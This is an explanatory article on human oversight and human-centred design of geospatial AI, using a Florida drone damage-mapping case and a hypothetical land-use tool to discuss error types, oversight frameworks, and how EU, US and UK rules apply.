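# Human oversight and human-centred design of geospatial AI for planning and emergency decisions

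## How geospatial AI enters a decision, and what human oversight means

Geospatial AI (GeoAI) is machine learning that works on data tied to places, such as satellite images, drone photographs, maps and sensor readings. Planners use it to classify land use and find informal settlements, and emergency services use it to forecast floods and map damage. *AI for Spatial Mapping and Analysis* (Baycheva-Merger, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for the UN's human settlements programme, lists dozens of such uses, from traffic lights to property tax.

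Most of these systems provide decision support, meaning output that informs a decision for which a person or body remains responsible. For example, an official may use a damage map when deciding whether to order an evacuation, or a land-use layer when deciding whether to refuse a permit. This official, the decision-maker, may never see the photographs behind the map. Often a reviewer checks individual outputs before or after someone uses them. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. It is one part of human-centred design, a wider aim that *Human-centered Geospatial Data Science* (Kang, 2025) ties to people's experience of places and to privacy, fairness and explainability.

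The errors a reviewer can catch depend on where they enter the process, so it helps to follow one output from the image to the action.

### From image to action

The discussion uses one real case and one hypothetical one. In the real case, a team mapped building damage from drone images in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) describe how the system worked and what went wrong. In the hypothetical case, a planning office classifies land use from aerial images and compares the result with its zoning plan. In *Human-centered GeoAI foundation models*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2025) recommend GeoAI for this comparison as a cheap way to see where actual use differs from planned use.

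In the first step, collection, a drone photographs the area and mapping software stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. Wireless coverage was poor at Dekle Beach after Hurricane Helene, so the image was sent at a reduced resolution of 25.3 cm per pixel, compared with 1.65 cm for another image from the same storm. The researchers judged the model's output for Dekle Beach invalid and withheld it. When they later obtained the full-resolution image and ran the model again, 82.6% of the building labels changed.

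The planning office can have a less obvious version of this problem, such as an image that predates a demolition. Kang also points out that cities and rich countries have much denser data than other places, so accuracy varies by location. Reviewers therefore need provenance, the record of the data's origin, date and processing, since a finished map does not show, for example, that someone shrank the image behind it.

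The second step is alignment with existing map data. The Florida model relied on building outlines from an existing dataset, and these often sat slightly off the buildings in the image. For Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 manual adjustments to correct 46 outlines, by about 30 pixels on average. The model gave 39.1% of buildings a different label when it used the corrected outlines. Both this figure and the 82.6% measure disagreement between two runs of the model, so neither shows how often the labels were wrong. Still, a label that changes when its outline moves by 30 pixels is a poor basis for deciding where to send a crew.

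In the planning office the outlines are parcels, blocks or grid cells, and the same data give different results when someone chooses different units or redraws them. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. When a block that is mostly housing is labelled "residential", for example, the map no longer shows its workshops. *An Operational Ethical Framework for GeoAI* (2026), a systematic review of 32 policy documents and articles, lists the problem among the risks that general AI ethics does not cover.

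Then comes the model's prediction. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, explain that the Florida model first labels pixels. Software then adds up the pixel labels under each outline and gives the building a single damage class. This is why alignment matters so much: under a shifted outline, the sum includes lawn, or the neighbour's roof. The researchers tested eight models on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were absent from the training data. The best one, which Florida then used, scored 0.554 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.175. That is much better than chance and far from reliable. (Some newer tools use a multimodal language model instead, which accepts images as well as text and answers in words.)

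For land use, the most important modelling choices are made before training, when someone picks the list of classes, the spatial unit, and the labels that will count as "ground truth". *An Operational Ethical Framework for GeoAI* notes that these choices shape what can be measured. If the list has no class for informal dwellings in the backyards of formal houses, the map will not show them. A reviewer who checks the map parcel by parcel will not find a mistake, because "residential" is a correct label for those parcels.

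The fourth step turns labels into a map or some other product. After Debby, the Florida team delivered files for geographic information system (GIS) software, bar charts, and two image maps, one with coloured outlines over the photographs and one with the outlines alone. The emergency operations centre had one GIS specialist, who was soon overloaded. For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These are easier to use but harder to check, because a table row that lists an address as "destroyed" includes no evidence to check the label against.

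The final step is the decision, such as which street an emergency manager sends a crew to or whether a planning officer opens an enforcement case. Even a label that fits the image perfectly can mislead them. Damage labels from aerial images do not always agree with assessments on the ground, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge, and a land-use class describes what a site looks like from above, not whether the owner has a permit. In every mission, about a day also passed before the researchers could get the images, so even accurate labels could show a manager the previous day's conditions.

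### Counting the errors

Evaluations of such systems often use the terms false alarm, precision and detection rate. Suppose a storm map covers 200 buildings, of which 40 are damaged. The model reports damage at 50 buildings, but only 30 of these are damaged, so the other 20 are false alarms. It misses 10 damaged buildings. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a person or model reports, here 30 out of 40, or 75%.

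A reviewer now checks all 50 reports and removes 15 of the 20 false alarms. Precision rises to 86%, but the detection rate does not change, because the ten missed buildings are among the 150 that the model labelled undamaged, which nobody reviewed.

Some evidence suggests that people under pressure check this way. A model for road damage also ran in Florida during both storms. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), practitioners inspected reported damage at once but largely ignored the "clear" labels, and they found false alarms far more tolerable than misses. This is field feedback, not a measurement, but if the pattern is general, reviewers mostly correct false alarms even though they consider misses worse.

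Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer who accepts a wrong label because the image is too coarse to show the roof is not showing automation bias, because the reviewer lacked the evidence to catch the error. Accepting a correct label is not automation bias either. An auditor therefore needs more than a high rate of agreement between reviewer and model to tell whether checking works.

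### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most usable definition of human oversight so far: a deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar, and the group behind it includes computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers.

"Deliberate" means that an organisation assigns the role and trains people for it. A GIS specialist who happens to notice an odd-looking roof is not exercising deliberate oversight. Oversight is usually also distributed among several people. One person checks single outputs, another watches the system's behaviour over weeks, and a third checks that everyone meets the legal duties. The work consists of monitoring and intervening. It is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, regardless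 of how many signatures, hours or map reviews it involves. In the storm case, the harm is a crew on the wrong street or a family whose destroyed house is on nobody's list.

Gaube and colleagues separate at least three layers of oversight:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the storm case, a reviewer compares each label with the photograph and corrects it or holds it back.
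- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns and changes the system. An engineer who sees that coarse images keep producing unstable labels could set a minimum resolution, or retrain the model.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. An officer at the state agency could check whether every delivered map has an inspection record, and suspend the supplier if not.

One person can hold several of these roles. In Florida, some of the researchers who built the model also inspected its output. They knew its weaknesses better than anyone, but Manzini and colleagues themselves say this arrangement cannot last, because researchers will not be available at every disaster.

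Oversight can succeed in three ways, each harder than the one before. In a *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the Dekle Beach image is too coarse, so analysts set the model aside and read the photographs themselves. *Error detection* means finding wrong labels and deciding whether to override them. (An override is any change to, or rejection of, a model output.) *Synergy* requires the reviewer and model together to do better than either alone, so the reviewer must also leave correct labels unchanged. The Florida team did not measure synergy and reports that it has no meaningful figures yet on the system's impact, so nobody knows whether inspection improved the maps, or by how much.

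To monitor well, overseers need to receive the relevant cues in time, notice them, and interpret them correctly. The storm case shows how each of these can fail. The full-resolution images of Dekle Beach did not reach all the researchers until the field teams had left, so no one could make the revealing comparison in time. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from a map showing only coloured outlines that an outline has slipped off its building. A reviewer who does see the slip still has to know that the label may now describe a lawn rather than the building.

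To intervene, overseers need the capability to act, including authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. The Florida researchers had the authority to withhold a map and used it. Feasibility is less assured. Making 13 adjustments for 46 buildings is manageable, but after Debby's remnants flooded part of Pennsylvania, the same team received 436 aerial images totalling 136.5 gigapixels, and correcting outlines by hand at that scale is much harder.

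### Writing the arrangement down

Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a documentation template. Users first choose the layers that matter for their role and identify which of these they are responsible for. They then describe the task and the oversight, and finally the loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening for each layer. The prompts are examples that users may remove or add to. The table below applies the template to the real-time layer in Florida, using facts from the two papers by Manzini and colleagues.

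| Template entry | Florida damage maps, real-time layer |
|---|---|
| Task and its risks | Label building damage for emergency managers; missed damage, wasted trips |
| AI system | Labels pixels, then buildings; unstable on coarse images and shifted outlines |
| People who use it | Emergency managers, with one GIS specialist during Debby |
| Organisation | Agencies direct the drone flights for their own purposes; the model uses whatever images result |
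| Oversight task | Keep wrong labels from reaching emergency managers |
| Oversight technology | Coloured outlines over the photographs; charts of confidence scores |
| Oversight personnel | Research team members, working remotely |
| Oversight organisation | Depends on the research team being available |
| Monitor | Inspect all outputs by hand before delivery |
| Assess risk and decide | Researchers' own judgement |
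| Intervene | Realign outlines; withhold the map |

The weak entries are the most useful because they show where a written rule is needed. "Researchers' own judgement" will not help a county that runs the system without the researchers, so the buyer would want a rule there, such as a minimum resolution for releasing a map. Gaube and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. None of the four trials was geospatial, and they tested whether the template helps people think, not whether it reduces harm.

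### Before, during or after

Oversight arrangements also differ in when a person gets involved. Under *approval before action*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for this. Under *supervision with power to stop* ("human-on-the-loop"), a person watches the system as it runs and can halt it. Under *review afterwards*, a person examines outputs that people have already used. Deciding whether to use the system at all, and for what, is a higher level of oversight than these three. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, describes this as human command and warns that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

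The choice depends on speed and on whether a mistake is reversible. Florida used approval before action, which was feasible for 415 buildings over two storms. The model processed them all in about 18 minutes. In a larger disaster, inspection would be the slowest step, and managers would be tempted to settle for supervision. Supervision only works if the supervisor can actually stop the process. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, has published a self-assessment list for this purpose, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without fear of reprisal.

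Reviewing decisions afterwards suits planning enforcement better than storm response, because a planning office can close a wrongly opened case but a rescue crew cannot recover lost hours. The EDPS suggests analysing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome in the sample. For a damage map, this means sampling some of the "undamaged" labels too, since a later review could not otherwise find the ten missed buildings in the example above.

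### Stated and actual oversight

Stated oversight is the human checking described in a law, a policy or a supplier's claims, such as a person checking every output. Actual oversight is the checking that takes place, judged by whether it finds and corrects errors. Stated and actual oversight can come to differ without anyone lying.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two cases in which staff had the formal power to intervene but their organisation made it hard to use. None of the paper's cases are geospatial, but several come from public offices much like a planning department. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.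 In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. Many passed them on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The EDPS concludes that if people rely heavily on a decision-support system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone and design the oversight accordingly. Some researchers call such heavy reliance "quasi-automation". A planning office that opens a case for every parcel the model marks has probably reached this point already, regardless of its policy on officers' discretion.

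A harder disagreement concerns how much weight oversight should carry. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is not fit for use until someone fixes it. Manzini and colleagues argue that every disaster produces data unlike the training data, so human oversight is the only practical safeguard for now. It is difficult to satisfy both positions with a model that scores 0.554. The most plausible solution is to narrow what the output is used for. If the damage map only sets the order in which people look at buildings, a house the model misses is still seen, but later, whereas it would get no visit at all if the map decided which houses to visit.

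## Finding out which legal oversight duties apply

Narrowing a map's purpose also changes its legal position. In the EU, the duty to provide human oversight depends on a system's intended purpose, so the same damage map can be subject to many duties or almost none. The United States and the United Kingdom apply different tests.

### What the EU AI Act asks of people

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk.

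Article 14 binds the provider. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
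- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider can meet these requirements through product features or through measures that the deployer carries out. For a damage map, a feature might be outlines drawn over the photographs, and a measure might be a minimum image resolution. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. Its rule that two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not to mapping buildings or flood zones.

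The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's legal duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

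Under Article 26, deployers must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, a duty that matters especially for maps. An EU agency that directed the drone flights for a high-risk system, as agencies did in Florida, would probably share responsibility for an image as coarse as the one from Dekle Beach, even if someone else built the model.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Legislators gave delays in the technical standards as one reason for the change. A provider who follows a harmonised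 standard is presumed to comply, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers quality management and not human oversight. A system bought today may well still be running in December 2027, so buyers have reason to put the Article 14 abilities into the contract now.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses of stand-alone systems under eight headings. It has no entry for spatial planning, damage mapping or flood forecasting. Systems for these tasks are high-risk only if their purpose fits another entry.

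The most detailed guide to the entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment on 19 May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

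The draft states explicitly that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a reviewer, because the Act requires human oversight of systems in that class.

Two entries come closest to geospatial work. One, point 5(d), covers systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders, or set priorities for dispatch. The Commission interprets "first response" to include organisations that run evacuations. A forecasting system is covered only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders.

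Point 2 covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not flood defence. The draft also restricts the entry to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, and the Omnibus narrows "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include a system that links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic, but they are hard to generalise from. Software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data is listed as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but not when an operator checks the anomalies, which is difficult to reconcile with the principle that human involvement makes no difference.

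A system that fits an entry can still escape under Article 6(3), which exempts four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment.

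The Commission interprets all four narrowly. Sorting files into fixed folders is a procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. Providing general background information can be preparatory, but giving a recommendation or evaluation specific to the case cannot. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate their circumstances or behaviour. A damage map that also used residents' health records to predict who needs rescue first would probably lose the exemption.

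Providers make their own assessment of whether they qualify, and they must document it. A buyer told that a product "is not high-risk" should ask for that document and watch for two complications. First, if a damage model feeds a second program that ranks streets for rescue crews, the Commission treats the two as one system. Second, as Secure Privacy notes, an organisation that repurposes a system for an Annex III use becomes its provider. A county that buys a general image classifier and uses it to direct ambulances would take on the Article 14 duties itself.

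### The American and British tests

In the United States, the main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies but not states, counties or cities, and it affects suppliers only through their federal contracts. Florida's county emergency managers, for example, would have no duties under it.

M-25-21 calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the EU, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. It must train operators to interpret the output and manage the risks, and provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe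 where practicable. People affected must have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. A waiver can be granted, for example, if compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations, which an agency responding to a hurricane could plausibly argue.

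In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and the changes took effect in February 2026. The rules apply to any organisation, public or private, that uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone. If the decision is solely automated, meaning there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

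Human involvement therefore matters much more to classification in the UK than in the EU or US. These safeguards apply if a planning officer only clicks "confirm", but not if the officer is meaningfully involved. Organisations therefore have a reason to overstate their officers' involvement, and the Act offers little help in checking their claims. It requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, but sets no minimum for time, training or evidence.

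A related EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could extend to a planning office that nearly always follows a model's recommendation, although the case concerned credit. The GDPR already applies, including to systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

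### Five systems

The table shows how the rules apply to five typical systems. "Doubtful" marks cases where the answer depends on exactly how the system is used or on a point no court has settled.

| System | EU AI Act | US memorandum, if a federal agency is the user | UK rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch prioritiser | High-risk | High-impact | Apply if nobody is meaningfully involved |
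| Damage map | Doubtful | Probably high-impact if it is a main basis for rescue or aid | Doubtful; the decision must concern an identifiable person |
| Flood forecast | Usually outside; high-risk if it recommends where to send crews | Doubtful | Usually outside |
| Planning-application tool | Outside, on the best reading | Doubtful; most planning offices are local | Apply if nobody is meaningfully involved |
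| Detector of unpermitted buildings | Usually outside; doubtful if it scores owners | Doubtful; most users are local | Doubtful for opening a case; apply to a fully automated penalty |

The *dispatch prioritiser*, which ranks incidents by urgency and location and proposes which crew to send, is the only clear case of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page counts as high-risk even a tool that only alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls waiting in the queue and leaves the decision to the call-taker. From December 2027, the provider of a dispatch prioritiser must therefore make it possible for dispatchers to understand and override the ranking, and the emergency service must give them the training and authority to do so. The service must also inform people that they are subject to the system. Article 26 makes no exception for emergencies, so the service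 will have to work out how to tell callers who need urgent help.

The *damage map* is the hardest to classify. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that uses data from drones and other sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are is exempt because it presents existing facts without evaluating them. In another, a wildfire system that clearly recommends where to allocate staff is high-risk, even though people make the final decision. A damage label falls between the two because "destroyed" is a model's judgement about a building, rather than a reading like a body temperature, but it does not include a recommendation about where to go. It is reasonable to argue that a map that only displays labels falls outside point 5(d) or is exempt. That argument largely fails if the supplier adds a ranked list of streets for rescue crews.

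The same map can become high-risk after the rescue if it is used to decide who receives public assistance. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance. The Commission includes software here even if it only flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate, since a flag can delay or reduce a payment. If an authority used damage labels to decide which households qualify for emergency housing support, point 5(a) would probably apply. It is less certain that every kind of disaster aid counts as "essential".

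The Commission's treatment of a flood forecast depends roughly on how directly the system guides the emergency response. Identifying flood-prone regions is outside point 5(d). Interpreting weather data before a probable emergency, to help commanders pre-position flood barriers or firefighters, falls under point 5(d) but is exempt as preparation. Automatically triggering a dispatch, or clearly recommending where crews should go, is high-risk. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by noting that analysts and a commander confirm the priorities, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on that, given the Commission's own position on human involvement. A safer argument is that the forecast supplies general information and leaves the allocation of crews to others.

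A *planning-application tool* might check an application against the zoning plan and recommend approval or refusal. Its recommendation can matter a great deal to the applicant, but Annex III has no entry for planning permission. The Omnibus also suggests that such tools are not high-risk. Its ninth recital, a non-binding explanatory paragraph, mentions bias in tools that score applications for public permits while discussing AI systems that are not high-risk. Point 5(a) of Annex III does cover tools that allocate social housing. For an ordinary planning application in the EU, the GDPR and national administrative law, such as an authority's duty to give reasons, provide stronger protection.

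A *detector of unpermitted buildings* compares aerial images with permit records and flags structures that have no match. The Commission excludes administrative offences from the law enforcement heading in Annex III, and says that the entries on profiling and on predicting crime do not cover the mapping of locations. However, a national label does not decide whether an offence is criminal under EU law, so a severe enough penalty could turn an "administrative" case into a criminal one. In Italy, building without a permit is already a crime. Even in a criminal case, the heading applies only if the system does one of the things it lists, such as profiling suspects. A detector that only flags roofs does not do this, but one that combines the roofs with owners' records to score who is likely to build illegally might.

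The Act's oversight duties therefore mostly do not apply to planning systems, even though these systems affect people's homes. Few of the Act's other duties apply to them, and the Omnibus softened one of these, the general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### Whether people can do what the law assumes

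These rules help only if the people assigned to oversight can do the work. Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that they usually can. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

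Green's first objection is that people tend to be poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants predicted outcomes less accurately than the algorithm alone. Explanations and instructions to use discretion do not reliably solve the problem. The finding may apply only partly to maps, because the experiments tested lay people rather than trained analysts. A damage reviewer can also compare the label with a photograph, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend.

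The second objection would hold even if some reviewers did well. A rule that requires oversight lets an agency justify adopting a doubtful system by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it. The Robodebt staff whose targets rewarded volume were in a similar position.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and adoption would depend on democratic approval. For a damage map, a county would have to show before the hurricane season that its reviewers find wrong labels under realistic time pressure, or stop claiming that review makes the map safe. Neither the AI Act nor the UK rules clearly require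 such proof. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could read a testing duty into that word, but the text does not specify a test. M-25-21 comes somewhat closer because it requires testing before deployment, though it does not specify a test of the reviewers.

A drawback of the proposal is that public approval takes months, and an agency that has to wait may fall back on a manual process whose errors nobody has measured either. This delay is a better reason to do the testing between disasters than to skip it.

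Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share Green's doubts but propose different remedies. They argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also keep a service running when the software fails, give an affected individual someone to talk to, or slow down a process that moves too fast. Someone who is bad at spotting wrong labels could still do these jobs well. The scholars want lawmakers to state which role the person should fill and to regulate the person and machine together. This answers part of Green's objection, but it does not help a county that says its reviewer is there to catch errors.

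In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux retains human oversight but assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux borrows safeguards from democratic institutions, including limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to justify choices. A planning authority could easily adopt some of these, for example by rotating the officers who review flagged buildings.

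Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier later found that Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. Without such standards, an emergency centre could buy a compliant product and give it to one overloaded GIS specialist. The clearest legal objection would be that Article 26 requires the centre to give its overseers "the necessary support", but the Article does not define how much support that is.

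## Turning recurring design principles into requirements that can be checked

Most ethical principles for geospatial AI are as hard to audit as a requirement to provide "necessary support". A planning office can promise fairness in good faith without knowing how to tell if it has failed. Turning such a principle into a requirement that an auditor can check means adding a measure, a threshold for it, and a list of the evidence to keep.

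### Which principles recur

Published lists of principles are a good starting point because they include things a buyer might otherwise forget. *An Operational Ethical Framework for GeoAI*, a systematic review (Suhong Yoo, Namseoul University, South Korea), brings many of them together. The review began with 210 records. Removing duplicates left 165, screening titles and abstracts left 50, and reading the full texts left 32. Half of these are scholarly articles, and the other half are policy documents, such as the EU AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and several technical standards.

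Two coders marked the passages in each document that express a principle, whether as a firm rule ("must") or as advice ("should"). Yoo then merged synonyms, which left twelve principles.

| Share of the 32 documents | Principles |
|---|---|
| 81.3% | Geo-privacy (protecting data about where people are) |
| 78.1% | Transparency; safety, security and robustness |
| 75.0% | Data provenance and quality; accountability and auditability |
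| 71.9% | Spatial fairness and bias |
| 68.8% | Lifecycle governance |
| 65.6% | Public benefit and sustainability |
| 62.5% | Human oversight; participation |
| 56.3% | Misuse prevention; inclusion and accessibility |

The coders mostly agreed, which shows that two people can apply the same codebook consistently. Yoo measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 and was 0.79 for human oversight.

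The percentages are only weak evidence that a principle is important, and they don't show that it works. Yoo chose the twelve principles partly because they came up often, and excluded eleven articles at the last stage because they contributed little to deriving the principles or had weak links to them. The remaining documents were therefore likely to mention the principles frequently. The documents also aren't independent. For example, the G20's AI principles draw on the OECD's, but the two count as separate documents.

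The count for human oversight, 20 of 32 documents, also depends on a broad definition. The review's appendix lists "human oversight" or "human-in-the-loop" among the principles of only eleven documents, eight policy documents and three articles. The review presumably counted the other nine because they include related ideas, such as human autonomy.

Yoo also provides a checklist for each principle. The one for human oversight has 13 yes-or-no questions, including whether the organisation has defined when someone may override or stop the system, whether it has escalation rules for critical areas such as flood zones, and whether its maps show uncertainty and gaps in the data. Others concern testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards and routes of appeal. None covers how many errors the reviewers find, so a county could truthfully answer "yes" to all 13 while its reviewers missed most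 of the wrong labels. Yoo acknowledges that the framework still needs testing in real administrations.

### Three frameworks compared

Three frameworks written specifically for location data or GeoAI show more clearly what designers agree on and what they leave out.

The Locus Charter is a voluntary set of ten principles from 2021. McKenzie and Hawes, in *Locus Charter*, trace it to two programmes, the Benchmark Initiative in the UK and EthicalGEO in the United States. *General Data Protection Regulation and the Locus Charter* (2022), an article in the trade magazine xyHt, reproduces the principles and describes them as a conversation starter, with no cut-and-dried answers.

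The UK Geospatial Commission's *Building public confidence in location data* (2022) reduces the subject to accountability, bias and clarity. The third framework, the UN-Habitat toolkit by Baycheva-Merger and colleagues, sets out twelve steps for a city, from choosing a problem to expanding a working system.

| Topic | Locus Charter | UK principles | UN-Habitat toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location privacy | Use the least invasive level of detail that will do | Keep data secure; consider privacy-enhancing technology | Aggregate or anonymise sensitive data |
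| Bias | Consider who is missing from the data and who suffers from being in them | Assess bias and explain who benefits | Test the model across different neighbourhoods |
| Accountability | People can question and appeal uses of their data | People can ask how an organisation controls their data | Named people validate, approve and monitor; residents can contest outcomes |
| Participation | No separate principle | Engage with the people whose data are used | Involve communities when choosing the problem |
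| Data quality | No separate principle | Brief mention | Check resolution, age and coverage |
| Human checks on model outputs | None | None | Required under set conditions |

The Locus Charter, the UK principles and the toolkit all address privacy, bias and accountability, but only the toolkit addresses human checking of model outputs. The UK paper uses "oversight" to mean data governance, which covers who controls the data, how securely they do so, and whether people can ask questions. A supplier therefore cannot show that people check its model's outputs by citing the Locus Charter or the UK principles.

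The UK paper also measures success by public support rather than errors. The Geospatial Commission held workshops with 85 members of the public. Just over half thought the use of location data was positive for society before the first workshop, and three quarters thought so after the third. This suggests that explanation can increase support. But support could rise just as much for an inaccurate system, so it cannot replace a measure of errors.

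Baycheva-Merger and colleagues come closest to setting checkable requirements because they give example numbers. They suggest that staff verify a prediction by hand if its error margin is above 20%, and that accuracy stay above 85%. They also suggest that cities monitor emergency systems daily and planning analyses monthly or quarterly.

A buyer should not copy these numbers into a contract. In the earlier storm map of 200 buildings, the model raises 20 false alarms and misses 10 of the 40 damaged buildings, so it labels 170 buildings correctly, or exactly 85%. With one fewer false alarm it would pass, while still missing a quarter of the damaged buildings. A model that labelled every building "undamaged" would also pass in any storm that damaged fewer than 15% of them.

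The 20% rule does not directly apply to labels such as "destroyed", because they have no error margin of the kind a water-depth forecast can have. The closest equivalent is the model's confidence score, but a buyer would first have to check that labels with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

In one of the toolkit's own examples, the South African municipality of eThekwini used a tool called BEAM to map about 1.5 million building footprints from images. The toolkit reports that this took 72 hours and mentions manual checks with municipal partners, but it omits the most important measure, the error rate.

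### Human-centred design as a process

A sensible threshold depends on who uses the map and for what, and human-centred design is an established way to find out. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), from the international standards organisation ISO, contains requirements and recommendations for applying human-centred design throughout the life of an interactive system. ISO confirmed the 2019 version as current in 2025.

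The process has four main activities. They were already in the predecessor standard, ISO (1999), and a short online summary, driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, lists much the same ones for the current version. For a damage map they could look like this:

1. *Understand the users and their context.* The design team watches an emergency exercise and notes who opens the map, on what device, how much time they have and what they do next.
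2. *Specify what they need.* For example, a manager without GIS software must be able to find the labels for a street within one minute and see the photograph behind each label.
3. *Produce designs.* The team makes several rough prototypes, such as a printed map, a spreadsheet with small photographs and a GIS layer.
4. *Evaluate the designs against the needs.* Managers and reviewers try realistic tasks with each prototype, and the team records where they fail.

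The team then revises the design, or its understanding of the users, and repeats the steps as needed. Userfocus, a usability consultancy, says in its guide to the older standard that evaluation means real testing and "not just convincing demonstrations", so a supplier's sales presentation does not count as evaluation.

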